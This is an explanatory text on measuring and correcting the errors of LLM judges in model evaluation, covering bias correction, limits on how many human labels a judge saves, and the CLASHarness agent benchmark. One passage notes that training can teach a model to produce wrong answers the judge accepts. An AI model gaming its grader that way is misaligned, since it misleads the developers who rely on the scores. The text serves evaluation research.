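Treating a judge as an instrument requires measuring its errors. People label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the researchers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts to get two rates. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In these terms, the earlier formula for a model's measured accuracy becomes

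observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones and accepts 62% of a model's answers overall, the model's true accuracy is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42/0.70, or 60%.

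The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between models and the researchers use the same rates for all of them. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of both models' right answers. It accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers but 30% of the second's, perhaps because the judge is the second model. If the researchers pool equal numbers of answers from both models, they measure a 25% acceptance rate for wrong answers and use a specificity of 75% for both.

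| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's score | 62% | 66% |
| Score after the pooled correction | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| Score after separate corrections | 60% | 60% |

The pooled correction widens the gap from 4 points to 6.2 because it divides every difference between scores by 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65. This is appropriate for real differences, which a judge's errors normally shrink, but here the whole difference comes from the judge's bias.

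Correcting each model separately solves the problem but requires many more labels. People would have to label about 150 wrong answers from each model for the difference between 20% and 30% to equal two standard errors. Since 40% of the answers are wrong, that means labelling about 370 answers per model. Those labels alone would be enough to estimate each model's accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 points, without any judge.

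A judge's error rates can also change. Training can teach a model to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, so the model's developers need to measure the rates again on the trained model's answers. The same applies to a deterministic check with known error rates.

### How many human labels a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels if researchers correct its bias as well as possible. They focused mainly on new models that may be better than the judge.

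Without a correction, such a judge can rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Two better models get the same 80 right, plus 5 and 15 of the remaining 20. The judge marks those additional right answers as mistakes, so it gives the first model 95 and the second, more accurate model 85.

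High agreement with people doesn't rule out such problems. If a judge agrees with the human labels on 95% of each model's answers, its score for each model could still be up to 5 points too high or too low, and the gap between two models' scores could be off by up to 10 points.

One way to remove the bias is to let the judge grade a large number of answers and have people label a small random sample. The estimate is

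judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers, and on a sample of 200 it passes 63% while people pass 60.5%. Subtracting the 2.5-point difference from 62% gives an estimated human pass rate of 59.5%. The best version of this method also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method in their setting is more precise.

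Precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human labels for the model being tested. With the judge's help, *n* human labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it, however many answers the judge grades. The main theorem states that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. Human labels are then worth at most twice as much. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels on its own still needs at least 500 with the judge.

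The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both simply right or wrong.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method is unbiased and doesn't use a model of how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- The judge's agreement with people is a fair measure of its ability compared with the tested model's, which means that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

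Judging can be much easier than answering. For example, checking that a completed sudoku follows the rules is easier than solving one, and a judge for such a task could save more than half of the labels. A judge stronger than the tested model can also save more than half. In a generalised version of the result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

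The savings are often well below the limit. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions, and the judge accepts 92% of its right answers and rejects 52% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with people 88% of the time, but *ρ*² is only 0.16, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 119 human labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the savings still stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

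Self-preference also reduces the savings. By the same formula, 100 human labels are worth about 200 for the first model in the example above and 163 for the second, because the judge is worse at telling the second model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased grader, including poorly instructed crowd workers. The results therefore also apply to deterministic checks, but a good check can do much better than a judge. With the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, and a model that is right 70% of the time, 100 human labels are equivalent to about 358 when combined with the rule checker and 133 with the language model verifier. This advantage is a stronger reason to prefer the rule checker than its repeatability, but it depends on the checker's accuracy on that task.

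### Dividing the work between checks and judges

Many evaluations use both kinds of grader. One approach runs a check first and sends a model only the answers the check rejects, since answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. This can add little time to training. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model used this way improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, while another such system gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

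A second approach divides the criteria instead of the answers. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a benchmark of 600 computer tasks in which an AI agent receives conflicting information from other agents. In one example, another agent relies on outdated data and reports that a software release succeeded, while a live dashboard shows it failing. The tested agent has to check the dashboard and restore the earlier version.

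The benchmark scores 3,284 criteria. Programs check 1,147 of them (35%), such as whether the agent entered a specific identifier. An LLM judge grades each of the other 2,137 (65%) three times, and the majority verdict counts. These include criteria such as whether a change to a file meets a described requirement.

A language model created the tasks, so the code checks could have inherited its mistakes. To limit this, the system fixes the correct value before it creates the images that contain the evidence, and runs a reference solution on a real computer system. A program then builds the checks from the changes recorded during that run. This guarantees that at least one solution passes, but a check based on one solution could still reject another valid one. Lai and colleagues also created a second version of the benchmark with a model from another company, and the ranking of the tested models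 hardly changed (correlation of 0.96).

The judge was fairly repeatable. All three verdicts matched in 97.5% of 19,419 cases, a flip rate of about 1.7% if every verdict is a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 regraded the results, agreed closely with the original verdicts (a kappa of at least 0.90), and produced almost the same ranking. But the regraders are also language models and could share the judge's errors, and Lai and colleagues list the lack of a human study of the judge as a limitation.

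The code checks provide better evidence on this point. The code checks and the judged criteria rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The two measure different things, so they needn't agree perfectly, but a judge that strongly favoured certain models would probably have produced a larger difference.

Lai and colleagues also used only code checks for several of their main findings, so judge errors can't affect those results. For example, they found that even the best models failed at least 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared file for other agents to use.

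Judge errors can affect the overall pass rates because an agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion. Tasks average between three and four judged criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that agents had met, and these errors were independent, it would fail about 7% of the tasks that agents had completed correctly. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 28.7%, the highest in the main comparison of 15 models, could therefore be slightly too low, or too high if the judge is lenient.

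The same uncertainty applies to the finding that agents are much worse at resolving conflicts than at investigating them. In one group of scenarios, agents passed 28.1% of the tasks that required only an investigation and 11.0% of those that also required a fix. These are overall pass rates, which depend partly on the judge. Recalculating them with only the code checks would show whether the gap remains.
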